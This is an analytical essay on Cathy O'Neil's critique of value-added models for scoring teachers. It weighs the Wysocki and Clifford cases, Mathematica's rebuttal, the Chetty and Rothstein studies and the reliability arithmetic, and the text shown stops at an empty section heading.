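# Cathy O'Neil on Teacher Value-Added Models and College Rankings

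## O'Neil's case against scoring teachers by their students' tests

Cathy O'Neil is an American mathematician who writes about the harm that scoring formulas can do. She earned a doctorate at Harvard, taught at Barnard College in New York, and worked as an analyst at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw through the crash of 2008. She then left finance, became a data scientist and started a blog, mathbabe. In 2011 a friend, the principal of a Brooklyn high school, told her that the city was using a complicated formula to score teachers and help decide who got tenure. O'Neil offered to explain the formula if her friend could get a copy. She recalled in a 2017 column for Bloomberg View that her friend had already asked for one and been told "it's math, you wouldn't understand it."

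The formula was a value-added model, which predicts each student's test score from past scores and background and attributes the gap between prediction and result to the teacher. O'Neil used such a model as the opening example of her 2016 book, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (paperback 2017), which also criticizes the college rankings of the magazine U.S. News. She defines a weapon of math destruction as a scoring model that is opaque to the people it scores, operates on a large scale and harms them. She contrasts it with baseball statistics, where anyone can look up the hits and strikeouts, the numbers bear directly on winning, and modellers can check their predictions against new games almost daily. O'Neil allows that the three properties come in degrees, and she includes some models that are still small because she expects them to grow. Teacher scores were already used on a large scale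 by October 2016, when more than half of the states were using them, she wrote in New America's *Alien Algorithms* (2016).

### How a value-added model works

People built value-added models to judge teachers more fairly. Judging them by raw test scores favours those who teach doctors' children over those who teach in poor neighbourhoods, and leaving evaluation entirely to principals exposes teachers to favouritism. O'Neil acknowledges both problems. The value-added method tries to avoid them by comparing each student's score with a forecast for that student.

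The modellers begin with the records of thousands of students and work out how last year's score, together with facts such as family poverty or a learning disability, goes along with this year's. In its simplest form the forecast is

P = a + bL + cB

where P is the score that the model predicts for one student this year, L is the student's score last year, B is a number standing for background (say, 1 for a child from a poor family and 0 for any other), and a, b and c are constants that the modellers fit to the data. The constant b is the share of any difference in last year's scores that the model carries forward into this year's forecast.

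Next comes a subtraction. If A is the score the student actually gets, the gap A − P is positive for a student who beat the forecast and negative for one who fell short. The modellers then average the gaps over the class:

V = [(A₁ − P₁) + (A₂ − P₂) + … + (Aₙ − Pₙ)] / n

Here n is the number of students, the subscripts number them from 1 to n, and V is the teacher's raw value-added. A teacher whose students beat their forecasts by 3 points on average has a V of 3. In the last step, many modellers pull the averages of small classes towards the middle, since two or three students can shift a small class's average a lot. The modellers then rank all the teachers and report each one's percentile, from 0 to 100. Most teachers' averages are close together near the middle, where a point or two of V can move a teacher past many colleagues.

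The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Value-Added Measures in Education* (2015), calls value-added measurement simple in principle but finds its premises "very dubious". One is that each teacher raises or lowers all their students' scores by some expected amount. To sketch the mathematics, Shalizi also has to assume at the outset that standardized tests capture everything that matters in what students learn.

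### Sarah Wysocki in Washington

In 2007 Adrian Fenty, the new mayor of Washington, D.C., hired Michelle Rhee to run the city's schools. In 2009 Rhee introduced IMPACT, a system for evaluating teachers. For teachers of tested subjects, IMPACT included a value-added score from a model that the consultancy Mathematica Policy Research built. The district dismissed the lowest-scoring 2 percent of teachers after the first year and another 206, about 5 percent, after the second.

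Sarah Wysocki was one of the 206. She had taught fifth grade at MacFarland Middle School for two years and was described in one evaluation as "one of the best teachers I've ever come into contact with." But her value-added score for 2010–11 was dismal, and it counted for half of her evaluation and outweighed the praise. Bill Turque of the Washington Post made the case public in March 2012, and *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) summarised his reporting for Education Week.

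Wysocki suspected that her score had suffered because her students' earlier test results were inflated. More than half of them had come from Barnard Elementary, where 29 percent of students had tested at an advanced reading level, five times the district's average. Yet many of them struggled to read simple sentences in her classroom. Barnard was also one of 41 Washington schools whose answer sheets had unusually many erasures, a common sign that adults have corrected the answers. Teachers there had a motive to cheat, since bad results put their jobs at risk and good results could earn them bonuses of up to $8,000.

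Someone else's cheating on last year's tests could lower a teacher's score. Suppose b is 0.8 and five students in a class of 25 start with last year's scores inflated by 10 points. The model then predicts 8 points too much for each of the five. Even if they learn as much as their classmates, they fall 40 points short in total, which puts the class average 1.6 points below prediction. If 13 of the 25 students, roughly the proportion from Barnard in Wysocki's class, had scores inflated by the same amount, the shortfall would be about 4.2 points.

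Nobody established how many of Wysocki's students' scores were false, and O'Neil says only that the explanation is conceivable. It fits Wysocki's glowing reviews, but another possibility is that the observers were too kind, a problem the district had brought in test scores to guard against. Jason Kamras, the official who had created IMPACT, told the Post that the erasures were "suggestive" but not conclusive and that the district had treated Wysocki fairly. Loewus reports that Wysocki appealed and the district upheld the dismissal.

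Wysocki was out of work for only a few days. Her principal vouched for her, and a school in an affluent part of northern Virginia hired her. The president of Trinity, the Washington institution where Wysocki was studying for a master's degree, wrote in HuffPost that she could not understand why Wysocki was "now teaching in Fairfax County." O'Neil concludes that a poor school lost a good teacher to a rich one, which did not fire people over their students' scores.

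O'Neil overstates the role of value-added scores in the Washington firings. She writes that Mathematica's scoring system had marked Wysocki and 205 others as failures. But Loewus reports that only 12 percent of Washington's teachers taught subjects that produced a value-added score. Most of the 206 therefore probably lost their jobs because of other parts of IMPACT.

### Tim Clifford in New York

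O'Neil's second teacher, Tim Clifford, kept his job. He had taught for about twenty years and was teaching middle school English when his 2008–09 Teacher Data Report, the value-added report that New York City sent to its teachers, placed him in the 6th percentile. A year later he was in the 96th. Clifford's own account, *Charting the Stages of Teacher Data Report Grief* (2012), includes a score that O'Neil leaves out, a 56 in the second year for a class he taught jointly with a colleague. The 56 makes the story less dramatic, since his second year as a whole looks good rather than exceptional. It also supports his complaint, because he received two scores 40 points apart in the same year, though the colleague may account for part of the gap.

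Clifford has explained the swing in two ways. In 2012 he wrote that nothing important had changed between the two years. He taught the same grade and curriculum at the same school, his students were similar, and he reused many of his lessons. He compared the result to a scratch-off lottery ticket. In O'Neil's book he attributes the low score to having many special-education students and many top performers, two groups whose scores are hard to raise, and the high score to having more students in between. The first explanation implies that the swing was luck, but the second implies that the model failed to account for the mix of students in his class, a flaw that would hurt teachers who regularly have classes like that year after year.

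According to Clifford, the city put the margin of error at 35 percent for math scores and 53 percent for English. His jump of 90 points is bigger than either, but a system that scores thousands of teachers will produce some extreme cases even if it works reasonably well for most. For evidence about ordinary teachers, O'Neil turned to the blogger Gary Rubinstein, who plotted New York's published scores and found that when a teacher had two scores, they were often very different.

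### The argument on mathbabe

By then O'Neil had been attacking the New York model for some time. Her first long statement, mathbabe's *How the Value-Added Model sucks* (2011), appeared that August and began with the tests. A child may do badly because of poor teaching, a missed breakfast, or a year spent on scientific reasoning that the test does not cover. This noise in the test results makes the teacher's score noisy too, and a teacher who wants a better score has an incentive to drop whatever the test leaves out.

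O'Neil then turned to how the city adjusted school grades for poverty. It sorted schools into bins by the share of students who received free lunches. The top bin, as O'Neil described it, started at about 45 percent, so a school where 90 percent of the children were poor was held to the same standard as one where 45 percent were. If average scores fell by 1 point for every 10 percentage points of poverty, the poorer school would start 4.5 points behind for reasons outside its control, and the adjustment would not correct for it. O'Neil wanted to replace the bins with a continuous function, which suggests she still thought the model worth repairing. The error could also hurt teachers indirectly, because a bad grade for the school could, she wrote, reduce a good teacher's chance of tenure to nothing.

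The tenure files troubled her for another reason. New teachers had three years to build a file, but the third year's scores arrived too late, so the superintendent saw only two scores, one of them from the teacher's first year in a classroom. Officially, the value-added score counted for 20 percent, a school-wide assessment for another 20 and classroom observation for 60. But a superintendent had perhaps 300 files to read in two weeks, by O'Neil's estimate, and a number is quicker to read than pages of notes, so the score might influence the decision more than its official weight. If her estimate is roughly right, the objection would apply even to a perfect model, because a hurried superintendent could still rely too heavily on the score.

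Her most serious complaint, at the end of the post, was that outsiders could see neither the code nor the data, and that nobody seemed to be checking whether the scores were right. Teachers had to live under a "nearly random system that nobody comprehends."

In a March 2013 mathbabe post, *Value-added model doesn't find bad teachers, causes administrators to cheat*, O'Neil discussed a scandal in Atlanta, where teachers had changed students' answers under a schools chief who collected $500,000 in performance bonuses. As a professional builder of predictive models, she called cheating "the easiest thing to predict" about value-added scoring. The Atlanta story supports a broader claim than hers, since any bonus that depends on test results gives people a reason to alter them. Value-added scoring adds a further problem, because this year's false score becomes next year's baseline. An honest teacher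 who follows a dishonest one therefore gets a worse score, and the safest course is to cheat as well. The post also reports a correlation of 24 percent between two scores for the same teacher. Pure chance would give a figure near zero, so the scores carry some information, but too little to decide a teacher's career.

On 22 November 2013, O'Neil also asked the city's education department for the model's source code under New York's freedom of information law. Newspapers had used such requests to obtain and print teachers' scores by name, and she thought it only fair that the public should see the code too. In *An attempt to FOIL request the source code of the Value-added model*, O'Neil (2014) says she received three letters citing complexity and then, in March 2014, a link to a white paper describing the model, which she had said she did not want. Readers of her blog suggested that the city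 had never held the code, because outside contractors ran the model. In a 2017 talk, transcribed in Naked Capitalism's *Data Scientist Cathy O'Neil* (2017), she said she had later learned that nobody in New York City had access to the formula.

The city did publish a white paper describing its method, which complicates the charge of secrecy. A trained statistician could learn from it roughly what went into a score. O'Neil objected that it did not show how much a score would change if one of the inputs changed, which was what mattered to a teacher who had scored a 6. Nobody outside could find this out without the code or the data.

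### The charges in the book

In the book, O'Neil objects most strongly to the small number of students in a class. Judging a teacher by 25 or 30 students is "statistically unsound, even laughable," she writes; a search engine company would want thousands or millions of cases, chosen at random. Suppose that students typically score about 10 points above or below their forecasts for reasons unrelated to the teacher. The error from chance shrinks with the square root of the number of students, so the average for a class of 25 will typically be off by 10/√25, or 2 points. With 100 students the error falls to 1 point, and with 10,000 to a tenth of a point. Whether 2 points is too much depends on how much good and bad teachers differ, which class size alone cannot show. Choosing cases at random addresses a separate problem. If principals give the hardest children to certain teachers, adding more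 students of the same kind will not remove the error.

She also objects that a value-added score is an average of error terms, the gaps between forecast and actual results that the model fails to explain. O'Neil gives the example of a ten-year-old in a poor part of Washington who may be moving house, worrying about a brother in trouble with the law or hiding from a bully. All of this affects the gap, along with the teaching. The forecast is itself an estimate, so in her book she calls the result "guesses on top of guesses". She was still critical in 2026, when she said on the SuperDataScience podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* that districts had fired teachers on "almost a random number generator." Her description of the error term is correct, but it does not prove much. Any comparison of a result with an expectation leaves such a gap, and the teacher's real contribution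 is part of it. Judging the scores requires measuring how much of the gap is due to the teacher and how much is noise.

O'Neil also objects to the lack of corrective feedback, meaning outside information that would show the makers of a model when its verdicts are wrong. If Amazon started recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls, sales would drop and engineers would fix the fault. But after Washington fired Wysocki, the district had no channel for learning from her new school in Virginia whether it had misjudged her, and the 206 dismissals themselves looked like proof that the system was removing bad teachers. O'Neil classes this as a feedback loop, like the one in which a poor credit score keeps a job applicant out of work and so lowers her score further. The comparison is inexact, because unemployment does damage a person's credit, whereas dismissal did not make Wysocki a worse teacher;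 it only ended the district's chance of finding out that she was a good one. Defenders of value-added scores cite studies by the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues, which followed students into adulthood, as an outside check, but O'Neil had already explained in mathbabe's *Why Chetty's Value-Added Model studies leave me unconvinced* (2014) that she did not accept them. A builder of the Washington model answered the book on Mathematica's website.

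Finally, O'Neil argues that teachers who appeal their scores, as Wysocki did, have almost no means of winning. Sarah Bax, a math teacher in Washington, spent months pressing Kamras for an explanation of the scores, and he told her to wait for a technical report. She asked how he could justify evaluating people by a measure he could not explain. Wysocki brought evidence that her students' earlier scores were false, and the district found it merely suggestive. Yet her own score was only an estimate with a wide margin of error, and the district had treated it as good enough to fire her. O'Neil objects that the victims of such models must meet "a far higher standard of evidence than the algorithms themselves." This part of her case depends least on statistics, and it would stand even if the scores were much more accurate than she believes.

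Schrag (2017), a philosopher of education, thought O'Neil's critique devastating in *Review of Weapons of math destruction*, but noticed that she does not ask for a better model. Schrag was uneasy about where this left teacher evaluation, given how unreliable human judges are. O'Neil concedes that principals have prejudices and wants someone to audit their evaluations too. But she has dropped the repairs to the value-added model that she had in mind in 2011. She writes that the model is beyond fixing and that schools should forget about building tools to measure a teacher's effectiveness "at least for the next decade or two." Until then she would leave the judgment to people, who may consider test scores among much else and should ask teachers and students whether the evaluations make sense to them. Mathematicians could work on models that teachers would use to measure themselves.

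## The case for value-added scores, and O'Neil's answers

O'Neil recommends leaving the judgment of teachers to people. American school districts did roughly that before 2009, and supporters of value-added scores thought it had failed. Principals rated nearly every teacher satisfactory. According to The American Prospect (2017), The New Teacher Project, an education reform organization, attacked this practice in 2009 and urged districts to rate teachers by "their effectiveness in promoting student achievement." Even Jesse Rothstein, a Berkeley economist and a leading critic of value-added scores, told the magazine that the old evaluations were "pretty pro-forma" in many places, though some districts did better with mentoring and careful observation.

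The few bad ratings that principals did give could reflect a grudge. Education Week (2009) reported that a Washington teacher said her principal let her go because she had complained to Rhee about repairs to the building. He had also found her lesson on the American Revolution "perhaps a little too middle class" and suggested that the students write a rap. Test scores avoid that problem, and O'Neil has never had much of an answer to it beyond wanting someone to audit principals' evaluations. In the comments on mathbabe in 2014, she wondered why "I know one when I see one" should make less sense than an obscure model, and a reader replied that principals too often call the obedient teachers good.

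### Mathematica's reply

Alex Resch, a researcher at Mathematica, answered *Weapons of Math Destruction* on the company's website in September 2016. Resch had built value-added models for Washington and for Charleston, South Carolina, and so was defending past work as well as the method. Resch first objected that O'Neil writes as though the scores alone decided a teacher's evaluation. In Washington they made up 50 percent of the evaluation, later reduced to 35 percent, and the rest came from classroom observations and other measures. Only about 20 percent of teachers there had a score.

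In Wysocki's last year in Washington the share was 12 percent, or 471 teachers, according to Bill Turque's article on her case, reprinted in NYC Rubber Room Reporter's *‘Creative ... motivating’ and fired* (2012). The cut in weight came too late for her, since the weight was still 50 percent in the year after her dismissal, according to Isenberg and Hock's *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year* (2012).

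It is harder to establish how many of the 206 teachers the district dismissed in 2011 had value-added scores. The education commentator Rick Hess reports in *Professor Pallas’s Inept, Irresponsible Attack on DCPS* that 26 of the 165 teachers dismissed in 2010 had scores, while the other 139 taught grades or subjects without them. If the same 16 percent applied in 2011, about 33 of the 206 had scores; if dismissals fell evenly on all teachers, about 25 did. Loewus (2011), in *D.C. Update*, expected that only a very small number had both a score and students from classrooms suspected of cheating.

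So Resch is right about the system as a whole, but value added was the largest single part of the evaluation for the few hundred teachers who had scores. District officials had assured Hess in 2010 that an abysmal score would not get anyone fired unless the observations were abysmal too. That did not hold for Wysocki, who was fired even though her observers gave her 3.2 out of 4. The district dismissed teachers it rated "ineffective" once or "minimally effective" two years in a row, and Wysocki was in the second group. *D.C. Evaluations Target Hundreds for Firing or Bonuses* (Sawchuk, 2011) counts 65 teachers dismissed that year in the first group and 141 in the second.

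A little arithmetic shows how good observations could fail to save someone. Suppose a teacher gets the lowest mark, 1, for value added, 3.2 for observations, and a perfect 4 for the remaining 15 percent. If the parts simply add up by weight, the total is

0.50 × 1 + 0.35 × 3.2 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.22

which is nearer to 2, minimally effective, than to 3, effective.

Resch also rejected the charge that the model received no corrective feedback. According to Education Next (2022), two of the five observations each year were conducted by "master educators", who travelled between schools and did not answer to the principal. Resch argued that the district would have noticed if their ratings had consistently clashed with the value-added scores. Resch also argued that Washington would lose students if it made bad personnel decisions, just as a baseball team loses games through bad analysis, because charter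 schools already had 44 percent of the market. The comparison with baseball is weak, because when a family leaves for a charter school, the district does not learn from this which teacher it misjudged.

Observers' ratings provide a better answer. Kamras, IMPACT's creator, told Turque that a mismatch like Wysocki's was "quite rare," but such mismatches were common in research elsewhere. *Value-Added Models (VAMs)*, a review of the literature, cites four studies in which the correlation between value-added scores and observers' ratings was below 0.4. O'Neil had asked for this comparison in 2014 and supposed that nobody had published one, but some researchers had, and their results supported her argument. If both measures follow a bell curve, then at a correlation of 0.4, more than a quarter of the teachers in the bottom fifth on value added would be in the top half on observations. Disagreement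 of that size is useful feedback only if someone then asks which measure is wrong. In Wysocki's case, the appeals panel declined to look into the cheating and ruled that the score "remains valid."

### Was the Washington model secret?

O'Neil's book calls the model a black box and "a fiercely guarded corporate secret". Resch called this false and pointed to five technical reports covering 2010 to 2014 and to free program code very similar to Washington's. But when the district dismissed the 165 teachers in July 2010, Aaron Pallas, a sociologist at Columbia University's Teachers College, complained in The Hechinger Report that the only documentation he could find was a guidebook for teachers. Mathematica's first technical report, *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added for IMPACT and TEAM* (Isenberg and Hock, 2010), is dated 20 August, about four weeks later. Teachers such as Sarah Bax,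 whom Kamras told to wait for a technical report, had reason to be angry, because in the first year the district acted on the scores before it had explained them. The second report, *Design of Value-Added Models for IMPACT and TEAM in DC Public Schools* (Isenberg and Hock, 2011), is dated two months before Wysocki lost her job.

Pallas's own article is a good example of the problems the delay caused. Washington's tests scored fourth-graders from 400 to 499 and fifth-graders from 500 to 599, and the guidebook illustrated a child's growth by subtracting 448 from 535. Pallas called the procedure idiotic, because the first digit only marks the grade. Hess replied that the example was a simplification for teachers and that Pallas should have asked the district. Hess was right about the method, at least according to Isenberg and Hock's 2012 description, in which Mathematica dropped the first digit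 and compared each student with others in the same grade. But Pallas, a former federal education statistician, had no document where he could have learned this. Within days, Hess conceded in *Value-Added* that Washington and most other districts "can and should do better" at sharing such details.

In the later reports, Isenberg and Hock list the inputs to each forecast: last year's scores in both reading and math, eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches, limited English, disabilities and attendance. They explain how they correct for luck on last year's test, and they warn that two teachers with similar scores may be "statistically indistinguishable". They also publish the coefficients, which show how much each input changes a forecast. O'Neil had looked for something like this in New York's white paper but hadn't found it.

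Even so, no teacher could recompute her own score without the records of thousands of other people's students, so she had to trust Mathematica's arithmetic. According to Education Week's *D.C. Discloses Mistakes in 'Value Added' Scores* (2014), the firm's miscalculations gave 22 of the 440 teachers with scores a rating that was too low and another 22 a rating that was too high. One teacher was fired because of an error, and the district was trying to reverse the dismissal.

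### The measure with the most spread

On her book tour O'Neil kept hearing that value-added scores were only one of many considerations. She replied in mathbabe's *The “One of Many” Fallacy* (2016) that the weight of a measure is a poor guide to its influence. What matters is how far it spreads teachers apart. Suppose observers give every teacher the same 50 points out of 100, and the district averages that with a value-added score x:

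y = (x + 50) / 2

Scores that ran from 0 to 100 now run from 25 to 75, but the teachers are in the same order. The observations make up half of the evaluation but don't affect which teacher ranks last.

Real observers do not give everyone the same mark. The general case needs the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the two measures are independent, the variance of the total is

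(v × S)² + (u × T)²

where v and u are the weights of value added and observations, and S and T are their standard deviations. Take equal weights of 0.5 and standard deviations of 20 and 5. Value added then contributes (0.5 × 20)² = 100 and observations (0.5 × 5)² = 6.25, so value added supplies 94 percent of the variance with 50 percent of the weight. Cutting its weight to 35 percent and giving the rest to observations lowers its share only to 82 percent. With spreads like these, the change that Resch cites would have made less difference than it seems to.

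It is unclear whether the spreads in Washington were like these. O'Neil relies on people who build teacher scores, who told her that observers find almost everyone acceptable or excellent. Isenberg and Hock published the spread of the value-added estimates in test points, but we can't compare it with the spread of the observation ratings without having both on the same scale. Sawchuk reports that 69 percent of Washington's teachers received final ratings in the top two of four categories in 2011, which suggests that many of them were bunched together. But in 2010 the district dismissed 139 teachers who had no individual value-added scores, mostly based on classroom observations. Teachers with scores made up about 16 percent of the dismissals and, by the next year's count, about 12 percent of all teachers. If only value added could identify a bottom group, that gap should have been much wider.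 O'Neil's arithmetic is sound, but her premise about observation ratings is unproven for Washington and probably too strong.

An accurate measure is not flawed just because it decides the ranking. O'Neil complains that value added gives "spread" without accuracy, so her answer to Resch depends on whether she is right about the scores themselves.

### The New York studies

The best evidence for the scores comes from the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, who matched New York City school records going back to 1989 with tax filings. In the first of two papers published in 2014, they looked for any bias from how principals assign children to teachers that remained after adjusting for the previous year's test results and other background facts.

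To test for this, the three economists used teachers who changed schools or grades. They forecast each teacher's value added from her results in other years and then measured how the grade's average score changed when she arrived or left. Suppose a school has four fifth-grade classes of equal size and replaces one teacher with another whose forecast is 4 points higher. The average for the whole grade should rise by 1 point. How the principal divides the children among the classes doesn't matter, because the average covers all of them. If the grade rises by only 0.8 points, the forecasts have a bias of 20 percent. In New York, the actual changes were 0.957 times the predicted ones, with a standard error of 0.034, so chance could account for the shortfall.

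The second paper followed the students into adulthood. Those who spent one year with a teacher whose value added was one standard deviation higher were 2.2 percent more likely to attend college and earned 1.3 percent more at age 28. *Value-Added Models (VAMs)* (2016) quotes these figures as the gain from replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one, but that would be a change of about two standard deviations. The effects are small for each child but add up to a large amount over a teacher's career, and they are hard to explain if the scores are random.

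O'Neil objected in June 2014 that the data began long before anyone's job depended on the scores. Because of teaching to the test and cheating, a score that was informative in the 1990s may be much less informative now. She compared the inference to saying that she must like blueberry pie because she used to like pumpkin pie. This is a good objection to using the studies to justify dismissals, but it doesn't challenge their findings about the earlier period. In the same post she wrote that she had never called the scores "totally meaningless", only too imprecise to hold individual teachers accountable. By September 2016 she was calling them little better than a random number generator, a stronger claim that is harder to defend.

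Rothstein (2016), in *Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis on North Carolina data and got almost the same result, a ratio of 1.030. He then checked whether changes in staff were related to changes in students' scores from the year before. They should not be, because a new teacher cannot affect what her students scored before they met her. But for each point of predicted improvement in the teachers, the students' earlier scores were already 0.144 points higher, so some of the improvement that the New York method credits to teachers had happened before they arrived. When Rothstein allowed for this, the ratio fell to about 0.85, a bias of about 15 percent. He traced most of the problem to classrooms that the original method left out of the averages.

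Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff confirmed the pattern in their New York data but denied that it showed bias. They said it was a mechanical by-product of using test scores to construct the value-added measure. For instance, an unusually good testing year at a school could raise both the students' earlier scores and the forecasts for teachers who had worked there that year. Rothstein answered that the pattern also appears when he replaces the earlier test scores with predictions from students' race, ethnicity and free-lunch status, which have no such link to the forecasts. His reply seems strong to me, though he says the exchange ended without agreement.

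Rothstein is more critical of the findings on adult outcomes. When he controls for differences between teachers' students, the long-run effects shrink by 33 to 80 percent, depending on the outcome, and in the comparisons that use teacher switching, none of them differs reliably from zero. He finds the scores themselves "meaningfully, but not overwhelmingly, biased", and puts the resulting rate of misclassification at about 25 percent in the best case, which is far from random but still high for a score that can end a career.

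### Where the statisticians stood

O'Neil wrote in 2014 that statisticians agreed with her. The American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014), published that April, supports her only in part. The association accepted that value-added scores predict teachers' later scores and correlate with their students' later results. It also warned that the scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, that rankings are unstable, and that more years of data don't help a teacher if the model always undervalues the kind of student they teach. Two months before O'Neil made the same point, the association noted that the supporting studies came from districts where little depended on the scores. The Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* interprets the statement more as an account of strengths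 and weaknesses than as a vote for or against value-added scores.

Critics have emphasized the statement's figure that teachers account for between 1 and 14 percent of the variability in test scores. The association itself cautioned that this does not mean teachers have little effect. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so 1 to 14 percent of the variance corresponds to a teacher effect of 0.1 to 0.37 standard deviations in students' scores. The upper end of that range is a large difference for one year of school.

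The New York studies and O'Neil's complaint can both be largely right because, as the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote on his blog, it is much easier to estimate how a whole set of effects is distributed than to estimate each one. Suppose teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and chance adds a typical error of 2 points to each score. The variance of the scores will be 1.5² + 2² = 6.25. With a thousand teachers, a statistician can measure that total closely, subtract the 4 due to chance, and take the square root to recover the 1.5 with little error. But any one teacher's score is still typically off by 2 points, which is more than the usual difference between teachers. One of Gelman's readers objected that a district can at least be fairly confident that its bottom 5 percent are worse than its top 5 percent, but granted that very little separates the bottom 5 percent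 from the 5 percent just above them, which is where a district draws the line when it dismisses people.

In the *Statement on NYC Teacher Value Added Model* of August 2008, the academic experts who had helped New York City with its model called the scores useful information about individual teachers, but declined to endorse any particular use of them for accountability, promotion or tenure. Pallas reports that two years later the city was advising principals to presume that a teacher with a low score should not get tenure.

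## What tests, courts and later policy show about teacher scores

New York's advice to principals made sense only if a low score usually meant a weak teacher. One way to check is to see how well the scores agree for teachers who received two. Gary Rubinstein did this in February 2012, when the city released its Teacher Data Reports on about 18,000 teachers.

In *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 1*, Rubinstein (2012) compared about 13,000 teachers' 2009–10 scores with their scores from the year before. In a second post, *Analyzing Released NYC Value-Added Data Part 2*, he compared scores that the same teacher received in the same year. Elementary teachers usually had one score for math and one for English. A fifth-grade teacher at P.S. 196 got 97 in English and 2 in math with the same children. Some middle school teachers taught one subject to two grades and had a score for each.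 One got 97 for sixth-grade math and 6 for seventh-grade math.

| Two scores for the same teacher | Teachers | Average gap, in percentile points | Gap of 40 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same job, consecutive years | about 13,000 | 25 | not given |
| Math and English, same year | 5,675 | 22 | 17% |
| One subject in two grades, same year | 665 | nearly 30 | 28% |
| Two unrelated percentiles (pure chance) | – | 33 | 36% |

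The 24 percent correlation that O'Neil quoted in March 2013 comes from the smallest of these groups, the 665 teachers with two grades. The year-to-year correlation was higher, at 0.35, and is more relevant to a school that wants to know whether this year's score helps predict next year's. mathbabe's *New Jersey at risk of implementing untested VAM-like teacher evaluation model* (2013) described both results as "next to no correlation", which understates the second.

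Rubinstein also exaggerated. He saw almost no correlation between the math and English scores, but they differed by 22 points on average. Unrelated scores would differ by 33, so the smaller gap implies a correlation of around 0.5. He also thought it damning that only 52 percent of new teachers scored higher in their second year. Rafi Nolan, a teacher whose scores were in the data, commented on the post that the city ranked first-year teachers only against other first-year teachers, and second-year teachers only against other second-year teachers. About half of them were therefore bound to fall in the rankings, however much they had all learned.

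Defenders of the scores responded to the 0.35 correlation by comparing it with batting averages. The magazine GOOD pointed out that a baseball player's average in one year predicts the next year's about equally badly, yet nobody thinks batting averages are meaningless. The comparison is awkward for O'Neil because she holds up baseball as her model of good statistics, though not because batting averages are stable. Gleason (2014) argued instead that the comparison shows how limited the reliability of teacher scores is, even when the correlations look impressive.

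### The margins of error

The city knew that its scores were imprecise and printed a range of plausible percentiles beside each one. In *Can Teachers be Evaluated by their Students' Test Scores* (2010), the economist Sean Corcoran averaged these ranges for more than 12,700 teachers. Scores based on one year of results had an average range of 61 percentile points in math and 66 in English. With up to three years of results, the ranges shrank to 34 and 44 points. Half of the math teachers had ranges that overlapped with those of at least 60 percent of their colleagues in the same grade. Two ranges can overlap a little even when the difference between the teachers is larger than chance would explain, but a principal reading one report could not have told most teachers apart.

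Corcoran also followed teachers from 2007 to 2008. Of those in the bottom fifth, 23 percent in math and 31 percent in English were in the top two fifths a year later. Chance would have put 40 percent there. Rankings were steadier for the top-scoring math teachers, 40 percent of whom stayed in the top fifth, twice the chance rate.

Houston students took two standardized reading tests each year, so he and two colleagues could score the same teachers twice on the same children. More than 17 percent of the teachers in the top fifth on the state test were in the bottom two fifths on the other one. Some of what looks like luck therefore comes from the choice of test questions. The scores also left out many children. Only 66 percent of students in grades four to six had results for both the current and the previous year, and among recent immigrants only 41 percent did.

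Corcoran accepts that value-added scores may correctly identify teachers who are persistently in the top or bottom 5 percent, but doubts that principals learn anything new from them. Even if principals already knew who these teachers were, that knowledge had little effect, because they rated nearly everyone satisfactory.

### What a correlation of 0.24 means for one teacher

Suppose that each score is the sum of a lasting difference between teachers and an error due to chance. If t is the standard deviation of the lasting differences and e is the typical size of the error, the correlation between two scores for the same teacher is

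r = t² / (t² + e²)

This is the reliability of the scores, the share of their variation that reflects lasting differences. At 0.24, chance accounts for the other 76 percent. If both parts follow a bell curve, a teacher who scores z standard deviations below average has this probability of really being above average:

Φ(−z × √(r / (1 − r)))

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a point. For a teacher two standard deviations below average, lower than about 98 percent of colleagues, the number in brackets is −2 × √(0.24 / 0.76), or −1.12, and the probability is 13 percent.

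A supporter of the scores can point out that the odds are nearly seven to one that this teacher is below average, while a random number generator would give even odds. A critic can answer that one in eight teachers with scores this low is better than average, and that half of all teachers are below average but nobody proposes to fire half of them. On the same assumptions, the best guess is that this teacher belongs at about the 16th percentile. The probability that the teacher belongs in the bottom 5 percent matters more for deciding whom to dismiss, and it is only about 22 percent.

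The result depends heavily on r. With Rubinstein's year-to-year figure of 0.35, the 13 percent falls to 7. Averaging also helps, as one of his readers argued. The reliability of an average over k years is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

so four years of scores with a reliability of 0.35 have a combined reliability of 0.68. But a New York teacher came up for tenure with two scores at most, and those are the teachers whose jobs are easiest to take away.

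Even highly reliable scores could still have the consistent bias against teachers of certain students that the American Statistical Association warned about. The 0.24 figure may also be too low, because someone can be better at teaching sixth grade than seventh, and the calculation counts that difference as luck.

### Teachers' "effects" on height

In *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (2019), Bitler, Corcoran and two colleagues ran a standard value-added model with students' height, which teachers cannot change, in place of test scores. They used the records of more than 360,000 New York fourth- and fifth-graders, whose schools measured their height every year. Fourth-graders whose teacher was one standard deviation above average in "value-added" to height were 0.22 standard deviations taller than the model predicted, about two thirds of an inch. The corresponding figures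 for test scores were 0.29 in math and 0.26 in English.

Bitler and colleagues found little sign that principals were sorting children into classes by something that the model cannot see and that affects both growth and learning. Such sorting could explain the height effects, and it would bias the test-based scores too. But teachers with large effects on height did not generally have large effects on test results. The correlation between a teacher's height effects in one year and the next was also zero or slightly negative, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for math. When the researchers counted only the effects that persisted from year to year, the effect on height disappeared, while the effects on math and English shrank but did not vanish.

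The study shows that one year of data can produce large teacher effects where none exist, and that the size of the estimated effects is no evidence that they are real. It does not show that teachers have no more influence on arithmetic than on height. The usual remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average, but this barely changes the ranking of teachers whose classes are similar in size, and evaluation systems mostly use the ranking. Bitler and colleagues list Washington's system among those that relied on a single year of data.

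O'Neil's phrase "random number generator" is therefore wrong as a description of the scores in general, but it is closer to the truth when someone uses a single year's score to decide whether to fire a teacher.

### What the dismissals did in Washington

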